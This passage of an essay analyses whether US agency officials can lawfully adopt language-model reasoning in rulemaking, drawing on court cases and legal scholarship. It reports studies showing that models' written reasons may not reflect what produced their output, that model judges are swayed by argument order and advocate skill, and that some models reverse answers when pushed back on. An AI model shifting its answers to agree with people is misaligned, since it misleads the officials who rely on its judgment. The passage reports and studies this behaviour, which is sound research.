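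Coglianese and Lehr's main example was a 2011 case about beluga whales in Alaska. The National Marine Fisheries Service had run more than 10,000 trials of a population model, and the version it considered most realistic estimated a 26% chance that the whales would go extinct within 100 years. The judge upheld the decision to list them as endangered. Coglianese and Lehr stress that the judge relied on peer review and predictive performance, and did not ask why the model performed well.

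Nobody can test the recommendation of a 30-meter ban for accuracy as they could test a thermometer, so the official has to check it personally before relying on it.

### Drafts by staff and contractors

Agency heads regularly sign documents that other people wrote. Coglianese wrote in a 2026 essay in The Regulatory Review that language models can do many routine jobs that agencies might otherwise give to junior staff, interns or consultants. A court wouldn't ask whether an economist's draft accurately reported the economist's thoughts, so it may seem odd to ask this about a model's draft.

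An official can ask the economist who wrote a draft which options she rejected and why, and she can answer from memory and her notes. Contractors can also explain their work, as EPA's contractor did when it acknowledged the weakness of its refinery model. A language model asked the same question would only generate new text, which might not describe how it produced the draft.

Agencies also know less about a rented model than about most contractors' work. Notice & Comment gives the example of SweetREX, a federal tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini, and says the government is unlikely to fully understand how Google trained that model.

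The law professor Ashley Deeks (2019) suggested that judges might defer less to an agency that used a black-box algorithm bought from a company, because the algorithm's prediction would rest on the company's expertise. Coglianese and Lehr (2019) conceded that courts had deferred to human decisions by expert agencies, but answered that an algorithm is "simply a tool selected by the agency" and can only work within the policy and design choices that people build into it.

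That answer suits a system an agency designs for one purpose. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model, because the vendor made most of the design choices and made them for other purposes. If the official has really checked the four reasons, however, the agency can claim deference based on the official's expertise, without relying on the model's.

Courts have also limited how far officials may rely on their own staff. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, cite a D.C. Circuit statement that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" of public comments may breach the duty to consider them, though they admit that the rule's boundaries are unclear. Comparing a model to staff therefore doesn't settle the question in the agency's favor, since an official can rely too heavily on staff.

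### Improper factors behind sound reasons

Arvind Salem, a legal research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, makes a more basic objection in The Regulatory Review: if a model's advice depends on a factor Congress did not intend the agency to consider, an agency that relies on the advice also relies on that factor, without any way of knowing it. Salem's example is a tool that Amazon built to choose among job applicants. The tool learned mostly from men's résumés and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to remove the bias but abandoned the tool because it could not guarantee that none remained.

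A defender of adoption would reply that the official has sound reasons of her own, whatever influenced the model. This reply is convincing if she would have reached the same decision without the model's advice, but much less so if the model screens many cases and she sees only the ones it selects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model screens 200 grants for overdue financial reports. Half the grants went to rural groups and half to city groups, and each half has 20 overdue reports. The model flags 18 of the rural ones and six of the city ones. The official confirms that all 24 reports are overdue and cancels the grants. Her reason for each cancellation is true, and she sincerely believes it. But rural groups were three times as likely as city groups to lose a grant for the same fault, and she could discover this only by looking at grants the model did not flag.

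An agency can sometimes find out what influenced a model, although Salem says it has no way of knowing. Amazon found a bias in its tool, and the official could find this one by checking a sample of the unflagged grants or by changing "rural" to "city" in some of the files. But such tests mostly reveal biases that somebody thought to look for, which is why Amazon could not offer a guarantee.

Salem accepts that judges can't see into human minds either. EPA officials might let cost influence an air quality standard even though the Clean Air Act forbids it, and a court might never find out. But Salem points out that an agency can choose not to use AI.

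Coglianese would probably disagree that avoiding AI is the safer choice. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented errors and biases in decisions by people and groups, some of which have led to tragedies. Their point is a strong answer to Salem when someone has shown that a tool does better than people, as an agency could show for overdue reports.

For a one-time policy choice such as an ozone standard, Coglianese largely agrees with the critics, because a language model's answer doesn't come from comparing the consequences of the options. The same problem applies to the 30-meter ban. An official can defend the rule after comparing the effects of both distances, but then the model has contributed little more than a suggestion.

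### How much checking a signature needs

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, has written most directly about officials who sign what a model produces. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) concludes from the humanities grants case that language models are tools, and that an agency makes a "category error" if it treats one as a source of authority or expertise. Ascher would let agencies use models to review research, find weaknesses in proposals and even draft analyses, but only where accountable officials can "meaningfully review and validate their work".

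In the grants ruling, Judge McMahon was deciding who was responsible for ChatGPT's classifications when she held that they had become the government's own. That holding doesn't establish that an agency can adopt a model's reasoning to defend a rule as reasonable, because the agency would have to show that an official actually thought about the reasons and didn't just sign the rule.

The Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Gemini, according to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Officials hoped the model would do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. The department's top lawyer wanted rules that were "good enough" and said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. Ascher argues that proofreading such a draft would not satisfy the law. In Ascher's view, officials would have to confirm independently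 that the reasoning is "comprehensive, cogent, and reliable", which might take about as much human judgment as writing an ordinary rule.

Ascher and Lewis base this on the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consider the comments and other relevant material before issuing a rule. They contrast this requirement with a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to cut a rule. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read 3,000 words once in that time, with no time left to open the record. The proposal also allowed a hundredth of a second of review per public comment. At that rate, staff would finish the logging agency's 20,000 comments in three minutes and 20 seconds.

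Ascher and Lewis also suggest that a model could make an agency unable to change its mind. Courts can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", though as far as they know, nobody has proved this in a challenge to a rule. A model whose output always supports its instructions might never flag a critical comment as valid. This is their most speculative argument, since officials can still read the comment themselves.

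Ascher calls the legal case against rubber-stamping untested. He and Lewis concede that pure rubber-stamping may be unrealistic, and they quote a former DOGE general counsel who said agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using AI. They leave open how their standards apply to more modest uses, such as that of the official who looked up all four references.

Ascher and Lewis would still disagree with that official on one point, because they think an agency that uses a language model in making a rule must explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model, as courts have required for other models. A defender of adoption would say this duty applies only when the agency relies on the model's output as evidence, and that if published studies support each of the four reasons, the agency is relying on the studies. That seems right for facts the official can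 look up. But the argument doesn't cover the recommendation to choose 30 meters over 15, unless the official made that comparison herself.

Deeks would also want more than an official's signature. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that judges should insist on some explanation of an algorithm when they evaluate an agency's reasons, and should ask how tools that sort public comments were designed and trained. Deeks notes that even Coglianese and Lehr accept that better explanations would make algorithms easier to defend. Coglianese and Lehr answer that the law requires an agency to justify and test its tool, not to show that each result makes intuitive sense.

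Most of the explanations Deeks had in mind in 2019 did not depend on an algorithm generating an explanation of its own output. One method is the counterfactual test, and another is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the original. Researchers had done this with a system that predicted diabetes, and the copy showed which factors mattered, such as cholesterol and nicotine dependence. A language model's written reasons are easier to obtain than either kind of explanation but are weaker evidence of what the model did.

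### How well people read a model's reasoning

An official who reads a chain of thought may believe she can see which considerations led to the recommendation. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple math problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed one.

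They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences had changed a later sentence when it was removed. Each person answered 50 questions. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Technical training, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the people chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

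One question shows why this was hard. A runner does three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." This depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well think it depended on an earlier sentence that gave the distance. The distance was also in the original problem, so the sentence that repeated it was unnecessary.

The test is rather artificial, because an official rarely needs to know why a model wrote one particular sentence. It also covered only easy math and two models. But it suggests that an official can't safely guess which of the four reasons most influenced the model's output and check only that one. To adopt the reasons, she has to check them all and decide for herself how much weight each deserves.

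People may also check too little because they trust the machine. Deeks describes automation bias as a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, and lists protection against it as one advantage of giving judges explanations of sentencing algorithms. A language model's explanations could instead worsen the bias, because the model can explain a bad recommendation as fluently as a good one.

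Human reviewers don't always defer, however. In Idaho, they raised most of the care budgets that people asked them to review. But those reviewers heard from someone who thought the formula was wrong, while an official reading a model's recommendation may have nobody to point out where it might be wrong.

### Good reasons for either answer

Checking a model's reasons works best when a wrong answer would have bad reasons. But many policy questions have good arguments on both sides, and a model can present the good arguments for whichever side it picks. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studies what makes a model pick one side on such questions.

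The study used 15 real cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the appeals judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments for the two sides. 20 other setups, some of them the same models with different settings, acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side and named a winner. The advocates appeared at random on either side, so if only the merits mattered, each advocate should have won about half the time.

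Suttle and Lillis measured how far the results departed from that. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the cases, a judge's persuadability is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the judge's persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. Zero means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

The advocate's skill affected every judge model's decisions to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. If a model weighed comments on the logging rule in this way, a timber company with a skilled lawyer would have an advantage over a landowner whose case was equally good but badly written.

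A judge should respond to better arguments, so some persuadability is desirable, but the order of the arguments shouldn't matter. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides' arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The 11% was for Gemini 3.1 Pro and may be mostly chance. With no arguments to read, one version of that model gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases. Chance explains much less of the 18% for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments.

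The study did not compare the models with human judges, who may also favor the better advocate. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, so people don't judge persuasiveness very consistently either. The models tested are about a year behind the strongest ones available in December 2026.

Even so, the results show a weakness in the adoption argument. Suppose the logging model recommends 30 meters when it reads the tribes' comments first and 15 meters when it reads the timber company's first. It gives four reasons each time, and all eight are true. The official would approve either set, so checking the reasons doesn't help her choose between the distances. A court might uphold either rule, because *State Farm* leaves reasonable choices to the agency. But Congress gave the choice to the agency, and in this example it depended on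 which comments the model read first.

An official who challenges a model's recommendation and sees it change its answer may learn only that the model tends to agree with people. Suttle and Lillis had language models acting as judges decide a case without arguments, then showed each one an argument for the other side. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw only the case and the opposing argument, but 55% of the time when the conversation also included its first answer. The problem varies by model, since one version of GPT-5.1 changed its answer 17% of the time without its first answer in the conversation and 11% of the time with it.

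A better approach is for the official to ask the model, in separate conversations, for the best argument for each distance, and then compare the arguments with the record. She would then have to make the choice herself, with good arguments for both sides.

### Options that the draft leaves out

An official can confirm that the record supports every sentence of an explanation and still miss what the explanation leaves out. In *State Farm*, all nine justices faulted the agency for never discussing an airbag requirement, an omission that such a check could have missed.

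The logging official is in a similar position. She asked the model about 15 and 30 meters, and it answered that question. A wider ban on steep slopes, where more soil washes into the water, might protect streams better at a lower cost. If neither her question nor the model's answer mentions slopes, she won't learn about them by looking up references, though a comment might alert her to them if someone reads it.

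The official can reduce this risk by listing the alternatives before she sees any draft and having staff who know the subject add to the list. She can also ask the model for options she has missed. This is one of the safer ways to use it, because a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it, but the list may still be incomplete after the model has added to it.

### Drafting, summarizing, recommending and deciding

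Whether an official can adopt a model's reasoning depends largely on what the official did before the model wrote anything. Public Citizen lists possible uses from finding subjects for new rules to drafting the rules and answering comments, and a single rule might involve several of these.

| What the model does | What the official does | What the official may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Decides first and supplies the reasons | Facts or reasons that the model added |
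| Summarizes | Decides after reading the summary | Evidence and objections left out |
| Recommends | Checks the reasons and agrees | Other options, or equally good reasons for them |
| Decides | Signs | Any error in the decision |

The case for adoption is strongest when the model only drafts. If the official has already chosen 30 meters for reasons she can state, the model only puts those reasons into words. She still has to read the draft closely. It might include a false claim that the agency weighed the effect on sawmill jobs, and a court could treat that claim as part of the agency's explanation. But she is well placed to catch the error, because she knows what the agency considered.

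A summary is harder to adopt, because an official can't judge what it omits without going back to the comments. Staff can check a sample, as they did with the labels, and read the longest and most technical comments themselves. Without such checks, a summary that leaves out the main objections closely resembles the skewed staff summaries the D.C. Circuit warned about.

An official can adopt a model's recommendation if she compares the alternatives herself and could defend her choice with the model's answer deleted. Coglianese and Ascher both require something close to this, though Salem would still worry about what steered her toward that answer. Making the comparison also takes up much of the time the model saved, so a short-staffed agency may be tempted to check the references and skip the comparison.

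An official who just signs what a language model has decided adopts the model's reasons in name only, even if the agency calls the output a draft. If the Department of Transportation's staff asked Gemini for a rule, received one 20 minutes later and corrected only the typos, the department would have to defend policy choices that no official had made.
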